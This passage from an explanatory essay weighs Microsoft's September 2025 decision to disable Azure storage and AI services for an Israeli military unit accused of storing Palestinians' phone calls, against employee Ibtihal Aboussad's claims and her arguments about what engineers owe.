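On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a far more specific allegation, that Unit 8200 had been using Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank made each day. They based their report on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company and in Israeli intelligence. Much of the material was in a data center in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to help prepare airstrikes. Microsoft said it had not known what kind of data the unit was storing, and hired a law firm to investigate.

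On 25 September, before the investigation finished, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Defense Ministry. He wrote that the investigators had found evidence for parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. They had worked from Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and internal messages, and had not opened the customer's files.

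Microsoft's two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the one in May concerned harm to people in Gaza and the one in September concerned mass surveillance, which the company's terms of service forbid. Still, a reader who took the May statement to mean that there were no problems would have been misled.

The September decision supports the surveillance part of Aboussad's case. She told colleagues in April that Microsoft's technology was helping the military spy on phone calls, and five months later the company cut off services over an August report about a vast store of them. That report also makes her later remark about "every phone conversation" less of an exaggeration than it would have been in the spring, although it did not show that the unit captured every call, let alone every text message and social media post.

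It leaves open the questions about her own work. Smith did not say which AI services the unit had used, or whether Microsoft's speech-to-text tool had transcribed any of the recordings. Microsoft also did not accept that its products had helped to kill anyone. The claim about airstrikes rests on the intelligence sources, and the phrase "AI weapons" has no more support than it had in April.

Maen Hammad of Eko, a group that campaigns against corporate power, told Middle East Eye that the decision would not have happened without the persistence of workers inside Microsoft. Abdo Mohamed, the organizer whom Microsoft had fired in 2024, more cautiously called it a "partial result" of organizing and disruption. Smith credited the Guardian's reporting. His account fits the timing better, because Microsoft had withdrawn nothing during well over a year of protests but acted within two months of the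 article. But the article relied partly on people inside the company, and the protests may have made them more willing to talk. Nobody has shown that Aboussad's interruption in particular made a difference.

Hammad said in October 2025 that Microsoft still held other military contracts, and Smith had said that its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. The status of the contracts at the end of 2026 is harder to establish. Microsoft still operates in Israel. In November 2026, Wolman's *אנחנו לא נסתדר לבד* ("We won't manage alone"), an interview with the departing head of the company's Israeli development center, put the center's staff at about 3,000 engineers, twice as many as when she took over. That figure doesn't show whether the military is buying more or less from Microsoft than in 2025.

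### What engineers owe

Aboussad has not set out her view of an engineer's responsibility in one place. The title of the 2026 podcast, *There Is No Neutral Tech*, is a fair summary of it, though the host chose the wording. She considers silence a form of complicity, so she wanted engineers who knew of a harmful use to act. She told Yaqeen Institute that they should pool their voices and ideas "to make a change or make an exit". She did not expect everyone to interrupt a speech, and said that groups such as No Azure for Apartheid could help each person find a plan that suited their circumstances and the risk they could bear.

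An engineer who stops improving a general-purpose tool such as speech recognition also stops improving it for deaf users. This is a good argument against quitting, but a much weaker one against the campaign's main demand. Calling the tool neutral does not make the decision to sell it to a particular buyer neutral, and Microsoft could refuse one customer while still serving the rest, as it did in a small way in September 2025.

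Microsoft also replied, in its May statement, that the maker of such a service cannot see what customers do with it. There is good reason for this, since hospitals, banks and newspapers keep confidential files on Azure and few would want Microsoft's staff reading them to check for misuse. A provider would have to surveil its customers to catch every abuse.

However, Microsoft could see more than the reply implies. It knew who the customer was, how much storage the customer was buying and in which country, and in September it acted on that information without opening a file. The May statement also described emergency help that Microsoft gave the Israeli government to find hostages in the weeks after 7 October 2023. The company approved some requests and refused others, so it was already judging how its technology was used. The episode is also awkward for Aboussad's side, because the campaign's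 first demand would presumably have ruled out the rescue work too.

Refusal may change nothing except the supplier. Mohamed said that as Microsoft withdrew its services, data was moving to Amazon Web Services, and he concluded that workers at the different companies had to organize together. A government with money will probably always find storage, since several companies sell it. But a forced move still takes time and money, and the next supplier learns what it is taking on.

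Abdalla's *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* finds that tech workers' successes in stopping projects, such as Dragonfly, Google's planned search engine for China, have become increasingly rare. Companies now retaliate more often against the workers involved, and write contracts that bar them from cancelling in response to staff pressure. If so, a protest like Aboussad's is more likely to end in a dismissal than in a cancelled contract. Her advice to act together would then be sounder than her own example, since she lost her job and with it any say inside the company.

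The advice to leave has a similar drawback. One Microsoft employee quoted in the Wisconsin Muslim Journal had been praying about whether to resign. The employee doubted that a Muslim should keep working for such companies, but worried that a supporter of Israel might fill the vacancy. Aboussad said people in that position could stay, as long as they did something.
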